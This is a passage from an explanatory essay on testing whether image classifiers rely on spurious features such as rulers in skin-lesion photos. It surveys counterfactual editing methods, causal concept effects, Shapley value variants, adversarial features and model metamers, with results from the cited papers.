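which is 0 when both edits make the same kind of change and 1 when the changes are unrelated. The table multiplies it by 100. The background column shows how often the edits changed the background, as a percentage of how often the background really dominated the classifier's decision.

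| Method | Decisions flipped | Background changed | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| DiME | 31.9% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Smooth counterfactual explorer | 100% | 103.9 | 95.5 |

DiME flipped almost a third of the decisions without changing the feature the classifier relied on most. Someone who saw only DiME's edits could easily have concluded that the classifier ignored the background. ACE's figures for background and diversity are less certain because they come from very few successful edits.

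Without the surrogate, the smooth explorer flipped only 2% of decisions. Without the lock, it still flipped 98%, but diversity fell to 7.4. Keeping the lock but removing the parts that limit how much of the picture changes lowered diversity about as far, to 6.5. An edit that changes everything at once probably leaves little for the next edit to do differently.

The advantage was smaller on more realistic images. In one dataset, which resembles the hospital's problem, a copyright tag in the corner of portraits correlates with smiling. The smooth explorer's diversity there was 30.9, compared with at most 1.8 for the other methods, but its two edits still tended to make similar changes.

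The search's success may also depend on the classifier. On the square images, about 96% of its edits flipped the decision and passed a check with a second network. In the later comparison by Bender and Morik, only 36% passed a similar check. Some of the gap may be because the later comparison used a classifier trained from scratch, while the earlier experiment started from a pre-trained one.

Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, adapt the method to large pre-trained image generators. For a blond-hair classifier, 44.4% of the edits guided by the original classifier's gradient also flipped the decision of a smoothed copy. Using a smoothed surrogate's gradient raised this to 86.7%. The comparison favours the new method, since the edits were tested on the same kind of network that guided them. Diversity fell from 75.5 to 62.4. Smoothing may have hidden some real ways to flip the decision,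 or some of the earlier variety may have come from random irregularities.

When Zeid and Bender strengthened the correlation between blond hair and gender, diversity fell further, to 35.8. They suggest that scores are low in such cases because the classifier relies on a few dominant features. That may be right, but a search that missed other features the classifier uses would also score low.

### What the lock can miss

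The lock can hide a feature that changes the decision only in combination with others. Suppose a photograph has log-odds of 8. Smoothing the border would lower them by 6, and evening out the colour or removing the ruler would each lower them by 3. The first edit smooths the border and evens out the colour, which flips the decision. The lock then rules out both changes. Removing the ruler alone only lowers the log-odds to 5, so the second search fails, and the engineers never learn that the ruler matters as much as the colour.

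Bender and Morik add that the smooth explorer has difficulty producing more than two edits per photograph, because it blocks the regions it has already changed. If the first edit changes the lesion's border, the second may not be able to change a ruler lying across that border.

Another option is to correct the classifier and search again. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) have a person or another model check whether each edit changed the feature that should decide the class. If it didn't, they add the edited picture to the training data with its original label, retrain the classifier and repeat. Once the classifier no longer responds to one irrelevant feature, the next round may expose another. But retraining produces a new classifier, so a ruler that appears in the third round doesn't prove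 that the original classifier relied on rulers.

### Grouping the ways into a class

Jain, Sangroya and Vig (2025), in *DifCluE*, look for several ways into a class before making any edits. They note that skin lesions can be malignant for different reasons, such as asymmetry, uneven colour or an irregular border. Their method uses a diffusion autoencoder, in which a diffusion model rebuilds each picture from its code. An algorithm called k-means sorts the codes within a class into groups. A simple linear classifier then finds a direction w_j that leads towards group j, and the edit is

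$$z' = z + \alpha\,w_j$$

where z is the picture's code and α sets the size of the change. Each group gets its own edit, so an easy way into the class doesn't crowd out the others.

To test this, Jain and colleagues gave two kinds of portrait the same label, for example people with blond hair and people with a fringe. They then edited portraits that had neither feature and used a separate network to check whether each edit added the intended feature. Across four pairs of features, the edits succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 53% for an earlier method, DISSECT.

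The groups come from labelled data, though, not from the classifier under investigation. Finding a group of malignant photographs with rulers would show that some malignant photographs contain rulers, but not whether the hospital's classifier uses them. The hospital's engineers could instead group the photographs that their classifier classifies as malignant, make the edits, and run the classifier on the edited photographs.

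The engineers would also have to choose the number of groups. Jain and colleagues knew that they had merged two attributes and asked for two groups. If the engineers also asked for two, k-means might separate dark skin from light skin and leave rulers in both groups. A small set of photographs in which the ruler is the only sign of malignancy would be especially easy to miss.

### Why no list of edits is complete

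Any search scores a finite number of pictures. If none of them showed a visible ruler, the search cannot distinguish the hospital's classifier from one that is identical except that it adds 3 to the log-odds whenever a ruler is clearly visible. Both classifiers would have given the same scores and gradients at every step, so the same search with the same random numbers would have returned exactly the same edits for both, whether it made 200 edits or two million.

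The smooth explorer's surrogate may train on some photographs with rulers, which would help distinguish these two classifiers. But the same argument applies to a classifier that responds to rulers only beside an unusual type of lesion, if neither the search nor the training used a picture with that combination.

Running the search more times from different random starts can reduce the chance that it never tries a ruler. If 300 independent runs return no rulers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on how often this search returns one. That doesn't limit how much a ruler can change the score, because the search may lead to other edits every time.

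## Can adding or removing the feature measure reliance on it?

The hospital's engineers can check for reliance on rulers with the named-feature test described earlier, which compares the classifier's scores on the same photographs with and without a ruler. This ensures that the classifier scores pictures of rulers, which may never happen in a search. The hard part is making two versions of a photograph that differ only in the ruler.

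### Matched pairs and group averages

The average difference in score across these pairs is the ruler's average effect, which Goyal and colleagues call the causal concept effect. It is easy to confuse with a plain group comparison, which subtracts the average score f of the photographs X without a ruler (C = 0) from that of the photographs with one (C = 1):

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid C=0]$$

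Suppose the classifier starts every photograph at a score of 0.30, adds 0.20 if body hair is visible, and adds 0.05 if there is a ruler. The clinic that uses rulers doesn't shave the skin first, so hair is visible in 80 of the 100 photographs with a ruler, but in 30 of the 100 without one. The average score is 0.51 with a ruler and 0.36 without, a difference of 0.15. The ruler's average effect is only 0.05, and the other 0.10 comes from hair.

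Goyal and colleagues compared the two measures on the coloured bars described earlier and on photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with the same cut-out object pasted in. Because they had built these images, they could find the true effect by recolouring a bar or leaving out the object and seeing how the score changed.

They also estimated the effect with a variational autoencoder, which can generate new images from random codes. Theirs took the feature as a separate input, so they could generate two images from the same code, one with the feature and one without, and compare the scores. They could also encode a real image, generate a version with the feature added or removed, and compare that version with the original. The table shows the results for five classifiers. The percentages are the shares of each class that had the feature, either a red bar or the pasted object.

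| Images | True effect | Two generated images | Real image and generated version | Group comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The group comparison overestimated the effect every time. Comparing pairs of generated images gave results close to the true effect, but comparing a real image with a generated one often greatly underestimated it. In the second row, the true effect was 0.39 but the real-to-generated comparison gave 0.04, so someone with only that figure would have concluded that the classifier almost ignored colour.

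One possible reason is that the autoencoder changes an image by rebuilding it, and this affects only one side of the comparison. Another is that the code for a real image may still encode its colour, so flipping the separate input would change too little. The method isn't always this poor. For blond hair in portraits it gave 0.51, close to the 0.52 from edits by another generator, StarGAN, although nobody knows the true effect there.

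### Taking the feature out

If a photograph already contains a ruler, the engineers need to replace it with something else. A grey rectangle or a blur is easy to make, but the classifier may react to the replacement itself.

Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, instead used an inpainter, a generator that fills a masked region with content that suits the surroundings. They tested a standard classifier on 1,000 bird photographs, and it named the species correctly in 92.3% of them. Accuracy fell to 26.4% when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they painted it grey, and 8.9% when they replaced it using the inpainter. A blurred or grey bird keeps its outline, so neither of those methods fully removes it.

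Random noise lowered accuracy further, to 4.4%. But a patch of static may cause errors of its own as well as hiding the bird, so the larger drop doesn't make noise the better method.

One of their examples shows how badly a crude removal can mislead. A classifier assigned the correct class a probability of 0.832 for a photograph of a freight car. When they greyed out pieces of the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003, as if the classifier depended almost entirely on the background. When they inpainted the same pieces instead, the probability was 0.898.

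Inpainters have their own failures. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and used an inpainter to fill in everything around it, the inpainter drew feathers and beaks in the background. Removing a ruler from skin should be easier, because the gap is surrounded mostly by skin. But if the mask misses a few tick marks at the edge, the inpainter may well continue them and redraw the ruler.

Some features have no region to mask. An Alzheimer's classifier might depend on the volume of the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in the disease, and a scan with the hippocampus cut out would not be a realistic scan. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* describes a way to give every image the same value of such a feature, so that the feature can no longer help the classifier:

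1. An autoencoder turns the image into a code z.
2. The code moves in the direction that changes the feature fastest in the rebuilt image. With D for the decoder, which rebuilds the image, and m for the function that measures the feature, the path follows
$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \nabla_z\, m(D(z))$$
forwards if the value is too low and backwards if it is too high.
3. The movement stops when the feature reaches its average over the dataset.

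The researchers then measure how much accuracy the classifier loses on the altered images. As a baseline, they do the same with ten random features. Collapsing hippocampal volume lowered the Alzheimer's classifier's accuracy from 82.1% on the original scans to 53.0%, close to guessing, while collapsing the random features lowered it to 81.6%. Collapsing the brightness or aspect ratio of the hippocampus made little difference.

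Changing volume directly in the pixels, without the autoencoder to keep the scans realistic, reduced accuracy only to 77.2%. An edit that moves samples off the data manifold can therefore make a classifier seem much less dependent on a feature than it is.

The engineers could use this method for rulers if they had a smooth measure of how visible a ruler is. But accuracy is a poor measure of reliance. If rulers change as many verdicts from wrong to right as from right to wrong, removing them all will change many verdicts without changing accuracy. The engineers should therefore record the change in each photograph's score too.

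### When the edit changes more than the ruler

The main objection to all these methods is that an edit rarely changes only one thing. Suppose the classifier adds 0.20 for hair and 0.05 for a ruler, and the software that removes rulers also smooths away the hair in half of the hairy photographs. In the 100 photographs with rulers, the number with visible hair drops from 80 to 40, and the average score from 0.51 to 0.38. The engineers would report an effect of 0.13 for the ruler, more than twice the true effect of 0.05.

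An edit's side effects can also hide the effect of the feature. Suppose the engineers add rulers to the 100 photographs that lack them, and the editor also removes the hair from 25 of the 30 that show it. Adding the rulers raises the average score by 0.05 and removing the hair lowers it by 0.05, so the measured effect is zero even though the classifier responds to the ruler in every photograph.

This seems to happen with real edits. *Measuring Feature Dependency* used two classes of ellipse that differed only in aspect ratio. Giving all the ellipses the same aspect ratio lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 49.4%, as expected. But giving them all the same vertical position, which is irrelevant to the classes, also lowered it, to 75.0%. The random features gave 78.6%. Some of that loss probably comes from the edits damaging the ellipses' shape. The causal concept effect was also misleading in this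 experiment, with a score of at least 0.3 for the ellipse's size, which is irrelevant to the classes too. The paper suggests that the generator used for that score didn't hold the features at the values it was given.

### Measuring the unintended changes

The engineers can check what else the edit changed. In the last example, they could count the photographs with visible hair before and after the edit. The count would fall from 30 to 5, and they would know not to trust their zero. For a small object such as a ruler, they can also copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region, so that any side effects stay inside it. Checking for other changes, however, only covers the features somebody thought to list.

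Checking by eye is slow, and other classifiers can do some of the work. This is the idea behind counterfactual alignment, the method that Cohen and colleagues used on faces. With f_b for the classifier whose score the edit lowers and f₁ for a second classifier, the relative change is

$$\frac{f_1(x') - f_1(x)}{f_b(x') - f_b(x)}$$

where x′ is the edited image and x is the original as the autoencoder rebuilds it. A value near 1 means that the two scores moved together, and a value near 0 means that the second classifier hardly reacted. Because x and x′ have both been through the autoencoder, flaws that it adds to every image should largely cancel.

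Cohen and colleagues tested whether the method could find a known bias by adding 0.3 times the score of an arched-eyebrows classifier to a smile classifier. On an example portrait, the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01 with the original smile classifier and 0.97 with the altered one. The eyebrows also changed visibly in the edited portrait.

They then studied classifiers that separate waterbirds from landbirds, trained on pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear over water. For an ordinary classifier, the relative change with a water detector was 0.35. Training designed to reduce reliance on the background lowered it to 0.25 and raised the classifier's AUC on pictures with the usual pairing reversed from 0.69 to 0.92. Another training method with the same aim gave a relative change of 0.42 and an AUC of 0.65, so the two measures at least agree on which method worked. But the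 autoencoder had trouble altering birds, and the edits may have missed part of what each classifier used.

The engineers could put a ruler detector in the place of f₁, but a relative change of zero would be weak evidence that the malignancy classifier ignores rulers. The edit can lower the malignancy score by changing anything in the image, so it may leave the ruler alone. The detector may also be faulty. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a "beach" classifier that responds to cows. If an edit replaced a beach with a farm, this classifier's output would not change. Their method would be more useful to the engineers if they edited the ruler on purpose, then ran detectors for hair, ink and lesion size to see what else the edit changed.

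### Generators that keep features apart

Another reply is to prevent the side effects, with a generator that treats each feature as a separate cause of the picture. Goyal and colleagues write such a process as

$$I = g(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k, \epsilon)$$

where C₀ might be the ruler, C₁ the hair and so on, and ε covers everything else. In real photographs the causes are correlated. In the model, an engineer can set C₀ by hand and leave the others alone, even if that gives a combination that clinics seldom see.

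A trained generator only approximates this. If the rulers in its training images mostly appear with hair, it may draw hair whenever the ruler input is on. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder probably reduces this problem without removing it, and they propose two tests. Changing the class should have a large effect on a good classifier's score, and changing a meaningless random label should have none. On coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. A generator that fails either test is unsuitable, but passing both is only mildly reassuring because neither test involves two features that tend to occur together.

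StyleGAN separates features more loosely, because many of its style numbers each control one visible property. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) uses this to test classifiers without a prepared list of features. Its tool, Detect, estimates which of 9,088 style numbers the classifier's score is most sensitive to, changes those one at a time, and keeps the changes that substantially lower the score. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, then compares the original and edited images to assess whether the edit altered what the classifier is meant to recognise.

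Two classifiers that detect eyeglasses were each more than 99% accurate on test data. A test set alone would not have revealed that changing the eyebrows or the sunlight in a portrait could lower the score, and sometimes flip the answer, although the glasses had not changed.

The separation is far from perfect. On a published measure of how well single numbers control single properties, StyleGAN's style numbers score 0.75, compared with 0.54 for the older way of controlling the same generator. Chen and colleagues classify mixed edits by the clearer change, so an edit that clearly changes the glasses and slightly changes the eyebrows counts as a change to the glasses. This rule is reasonable for sorting thousands of edits, but the slight change may be the one that affected the classifier's score.

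Detect also excludes the style numbers that seem to have little influence when changed slightly. If the hospital's classifier reacts only to a fully visible ruler, the number that controls rulers might be excluded. Some generators may have no such number.

### Rewriting twice

A third reply is to accept the side effects and try to cancel them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *RATE* for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training in place of human judgement. To find out whether a reward model favours, say, a positive tone, they ask a language model to rewrite each response in the opposite tone and change nothing else. The language model usually changes other things too. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects nearly every typo it finds, whatever the instruction.

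Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of tone with the effect of corrected typos. Reber and colleagues rewrite the rewrite, back to the original tone, and compare the two rewritten texts. For a response y that has the attribute, with R for the reward and Re(y, w) for a rewrite that sets the attribute to w, the estimate is

$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

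Both texts in this comparison have corrected typos, so the typos no longer matter.

Researchers tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect on a reward model's score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. One of these reviews originally scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also removed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting that version to start with a vowel again did not bring back the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while the double rewrite, which compares the two rewritten versions, gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the group comparison and the single rewrite became less accurate as the number of typos rose, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero.

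On several leading reward models, the group comparison gave much larger estimates of length's effect than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people have measured it. Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so that conclusion depends on whether the cancellation works.

Their proof that it does needs two assumptions, and the hair example shows what each one rules out. Removing the rulers cleared half of the hair and left an average score of 0.38. If the engineers put the rulers back and the hair doesn't change, the average rises to 0.43, and the difference of 0.05 is the right answer. But an editor that has learned that rulers and hair go together might restore the hair too. The average would then return to 0.51, and the error would be as large as before. The proof therefore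 assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit.

It also assumes that the side effects and the feature contribute separately to the score. Suppose another classifier responds to rulers only when hair is visible, and the editor removes all the hair on its first pass. Neither edited version then has hair, so the measured effect of rulers is zero. Reber and colleagues say their assumptions are sufficient for the method to work, but don't claim that every rewriter meets them.

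The second rewrite is useful even if the engineers don't trust the cancellation. Removing a ruler and putting it back should leave them with much the same photograph and score as before. If the score has shifted, the edits are changing something else that the classifier uses.

### Edits written by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a text dataset in which people made the edits by hand. It started with 2,299 restaurant reviews, which crowdworkers rewrote as if one aspect of the visit had been different: the food, service, ambiance or noise. With the originals, this gave 15,089 texts. Five other people then labelled every aspect of each text, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal. Five people also rated each text overall from one to five stars.

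The ratings make it possible to compare a classifier's response with that of human readers. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to predict the star ratings. The table shows the average change in stars when an edit turns one aspect from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human readers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
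| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the classifier appears to react more strongly than readers do to service and ambiance.

Abraham and colleagues also asked whether existing explanation methods could predict these changes without seeing the edited reviews. Most did worse than a simple baseline that uses the score of a different real review with the same four aspect labels as the unseen edited review. The baseline had an advantage because it used predicted labels for all four aspects, while several of the other methods used none. The result is still useful for the hospital. If the engineers can't edit photographs well, they can match each photograph that has a ruler with a real one that has no ruler but shows similar hair and a similar lesion. This removes confounding from the features they match on, but confounding from other features remains.

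Human edits have side effects too. Many workers had to rewrite most of a review to change one aspect, and deleting every mention of the food makes a review shorter. The labels show that the other three aspects stayed the same, but they don't measure length or style. CEBaB is therefore a good but imperfect benchmark for machine rewrites. Someone who plans to use a language model for such edits can first run it on these reviews and check whether its edits give the same effects as the human ones.

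### Editors that follow instructions

Newer image editors take instructions in plain words, which makes matched pairs easy to produce. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, used two of these editors, FLUX.1 Kontext Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They asked a vision-language model a question about a picture and had it explain its answer. A language model picked out the visual detail the explanation relied on and wrote an instruction to change it. After the edit, the vision-language model answered again, and a language model judged whether the new answer and explanation fitted the change.

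The best of the five vision-language models tested had an average consistency score of 0.674 with one editor and 0.657 with the other. Using a different language model to write the instructions and judge the answers lowered the scores to 0.555 and 0.584. Changing the editor therefore affected the scores less than changing the language model did.

This doesn't show that either editor made clean edits, because both may have had the same side effects. Ding and colleagues say that edits must change only the intended elements, and suggest restricting them with masks and measuring how much the whole picture has changed. The instructions need checking too. They tell the language model to change only one key element, but one example in their prompt turns a male firefighter into a woman and also replaces the fire hose with a cello.

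If the hospital tells such an editor to erase only the ruler, it will probably get a convincing picture of a lesion without one. But the edit may also slightly smooth the skin or sharpen the lesion's border, and a dermatologist might not notice.

### What a measured effect of zero means

If the engineers have checked their edits and find an average effect of zero, they can conclude that these edits had no average effect on the score for these photographs.

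Even that conclusion has a margin of error. With 200 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.10 in the score differences, the 95% interval for the mean difference would run from about −0.014 to 0.014. A classifier that adds 0.01 to the score for every ruler would fit the data.

A result for these edits may not hold for others, because rulers differ. Two of the scale bars that Winkler and colleagues pasted in caused no significant drop. If they had tested only one of those two, they might have wrongly concluded that the melanoma classifier does not respond to rulers.

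The measured effect also depends on which photographs the engineers edit. Reber and colleagues separate the effect on texts that already have an attribute from the effect on texts that lack it, and find that the two can differ substantially. In the hospital's case, removing a ruler might change the score little because the lesion beside it looks malignant enough without it, while adding a ruler to a photograph of a borderline mole might change the score a lot. The engineers should test both removal and addition and report the results separately.

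Rises and falls in the score can cancel in an average, so the engineers should look at the individual differences too. If the edit changes none of the scores of 200 randomly chosen photographs by more than 0.05, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the share of similar photographs whose scores it would change by more than that.

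## What might the classifier do on inputs the generator never draws?

Suppose that every photograph in the hospital's data that shows a ruler also shows a printed patient label, and that neither ever appears alone. Let x₁ be 1 if there is a ruler and 0 if there isn't, and let x₂ do the same for the label. Three classifiers could then compute these raw scores:

| Rule | Neither | Both | Ruler only | Label only |
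|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10x₁ − 9x₂ | 0 | 1 | 10 | −9 |

The three rules agree on every photograph the hospital has. To tell them apart, we need a picture with one object but not the other, and the data contain none. A generator that has learned the data perfectly draws both objects or neither, so we can't distinguish the rules with its samples, however many we generate.

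Training doesn't determine which of the rules the classifier learns either. Suppose the classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and starts with random weights w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training photograph, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum reaches the correct value of 1, but their difference stays at 0.2, so training ends with w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.4. The score for a ruler alone is then 0.6, and a different random start would have given a different score.

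*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the general pattern. If realistic inputs have n values but can vary in only d directions, they satisfy n − d constraints, each requiring some function of the input to equal zero. Adding a multiple of such a function to any of a model's inputs does not change the model's output on realistic data. Here the constraint is x₁ − x₂ = 0, and adding 9(x₁ − x₂) to the rule x₁ gives 10x₁ − 9x₂. Photographs have far more pixel values than ways to vary realistically, so a classifier's behaviour on them determines almost nothing about its behaviour on other inputs.

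### Two ways to divide the credit

Researchers have argued about such cases mostly in terms of the Shapley values introduced earlier. The calculation starts from the average output, reveals one input's features one at a time, and credits each with the change in the expected output. It then averages over every order of revealing them. The expected output depends on what we assume about the features that are still hidden. With S for the revealed features, the two main choices are

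$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The interventional version draws the hidden features from the data without regard to the revealed ones, so it may combine a ruler from one photograph with the missing label of another. The conditional version draws only values that occur together with the revealed ones.

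For a photograph with both objects, when half of all photographs have both, the credits are:

| Rule | Interventional: ruler, label | Conditional: ruler, label |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 10x₁ − 9x₂ | 5, −4.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The conditional version gives the label credit even under the rule x₁, which doesn't use labels. If we reveal the label first, we know there is also a ruler, so the expected score rises from 0.5 to 1. If we reveal it second, the expected score doesn't change. The label's credit is the average of these two changes, 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25.

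### The case for staying true to the data

Frye and colleagues defend the conditional version. It gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically on real data, which seems right if the models will only ever process real data.

They also show that the interventional version can miss something important. They trained a network to predict from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in its output when they switched the recorded sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. Zero was correct in the narrow sense that the new network no longer relied on the entry for sex, but presumably it inferred much the same information from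 other entries in the record.

Their other main argument is that a model's output on unrealistic inputs is uncontrolled, because training never shaped it. In one experiment, they built artificial data with 20 features that normally agree, apart from some noise. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest. A model detected the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation would give those five features the most credit. The interventional version failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level, because it mixed features from different points and so created new outliers.

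### The case for staying true to the model

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the rule x₁ to argue the opposite, that an explanation crediting x₂ is wrong about that model. They distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers an algorithm receives as input. Rulers and labels may always occur together in the clinic, but an engineer can change one input and leave the other alone. We don't need to know why the inputs are correlated in the world to learn what the algorithm does with them.

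*True to the Model or True to the Data?* gives a realistic example. A linear model used people's age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement to predict whether they would die within five years. The conditional version credited body mass index, which the model never received.

The paper concludes that the right version depends on the purpose, and tests one case of each kind. In the first, loan applicants want to know what to change to get a better score. Changing the features that the interventional version ranked highest reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. However, the test changed each feature to its average value, and for a linear model the interventional value is exactly the effect of that change. The test was therefore almost certain to favor the interventional version.

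In the second case, biologists want to know which genes affect the response to a drug. The paper simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional version found more of the 40 because it also assigned importance to genes the model had not picked. This helps someone studying cancer but would mislead someone trying to learn which genes the model uses.

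A more recent summary, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), makes a similar division, recommending the interventional version for debugging and the conditional one for measuring how well a feature predicts the outcome in the observed data. The hospital's engineers are debugging, which favours the interventional version. But *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that changing a model's outputs off the data manifold can be enough to change an interventional explanation, so the explanation may give no information about how the classifier handles ordinary photographs.

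A compromise is to intervene but discard unrealistic combinations, as the manifold-restricted Shapley values mentioned earlier do. *RelShap* (2026) points out that the result may then depend on the quality of the model that decides which inputs are realistic. In the ruler and label example, the compromise leaves no pictures to test with, because every picture that separates the two objects is outside the data.

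How easily people can read an explanation doesn't settle the dispute. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found one version of Shapley values the clearest of those they saw. That version draws every hidden feature independently, so it produces even more impossible inputs than the ordinary interventional version.

### Patterns that people overlook

The example with the label is artificial, but trained networks do respond to things that a person looking at realistic samples would miss. Some of these are present in ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the tiny changes that fool a classifier carry useful information about real images. They proceeded as follows:

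1. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier labels the photograph "cat". To a person, it still shows a dog.
3. Relabel the photograph "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

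The table shows the new classifiers' accuracy on two sets of photographs. In one version of the experiment, the new label was random. In the other, it depended on the old label, so all dogs might be relabeled as cats.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label set by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

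CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the last row, a classifier that had learned only the visible objects would have called dogs cats and been wrong almost every time. The new classifiers must have learned from the faint changes, and what they learned also worked on real photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function of an image, including patterns that nobody could name. A classifier that uses these patterns shows in-distribution reliance, because they occur in real data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these patterns are hidden by methods that force explanations to look meaningful to people. A generator could hide them by smoothing them away or by drawing them where nobody notices. The hospital's engineers might then correctly conclude that their classifier ignores rulers, but wrongly believe that the ragged borders in their samples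 explain all of its decisions.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, however, that other researchers have constructed fooling changes from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of weights. Fooling changes are also sometimes meaningful to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image and did well above chance on most of the images.

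### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

A network can also respond to an image that looks like noise almost exactly as it responds to a photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made such images, called model metamers, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations at one stage as it processed a photograph. Then they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the noise image produced nearly the same activations at that stage. The later stages and the final decision match too, because they depend on those activations.

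People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten image networks, people's accuracy fell nearly to chance on metamers matched only at a late stage. Two speech networks gave similar results with spoken words. Changes to training or design made metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images or sounds.

Much of what these metamers show is specific to one network, because other networks often fail to recognise them too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that late-stage metamers could look natural when they had to be metamers for several networks at once. The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search for images that differ greatly from a photograph but leave a network's response unchanged. When this search targeted late layers of ordinary networks,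 other networks recognised the resulting images far more often than they recognised metamers.

If the engineers made a metamer of a photograph that contains a ruler, they would probably see no ruler in it. They couldn't conclude from this that the classifier ignores rulers, because noise that no person would recognize as a ruler might still produce the activations that the network normally computes from one.

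### What an optimised picture can establish

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined pictures made by activation maximisation without a trained generator. They showed that someone with access to a network can alter what these pictures show while barely changing its performance on ordinary images, so an outside auditor can't take the pictures at face value. Because most networks have not been tampered with, they also tested an ordinary one, Inception-V1.

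If an optimised picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. Researchers tested this by comparing, at each layer, the activations for an optimised picture with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, then, the activations for an optimised cat differed from those for a real cat about as much as the activations for a real aeroplane did.

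Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since those layers mostly respond to edges and textures. The low scores in the middle layers are more worrying, because researchers usually describe those layers as detecting parts of objects. The main result comes from one network and one method of making pictures, and a generator trained on photographs might do better. The hospital's engineers could run the same comparison on their 200 guided pictures. A low score would be a warning, but a high score would not prove that the pictures are reliable.

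Geirhos and colleagues also prove limits on what we can reliably infer from any such picture. Suppose we know exactly which inputs give a unit its lowest and highest outputs, and what those outputs are. If we guess the midpoint of those outputs for any other input, we are never wrong by more than half the range. Their first theorem shows that no method can guarantee a smaller error, because for any method there is a function with the same two extreme inputs and outputs on which the error is at least half the range.

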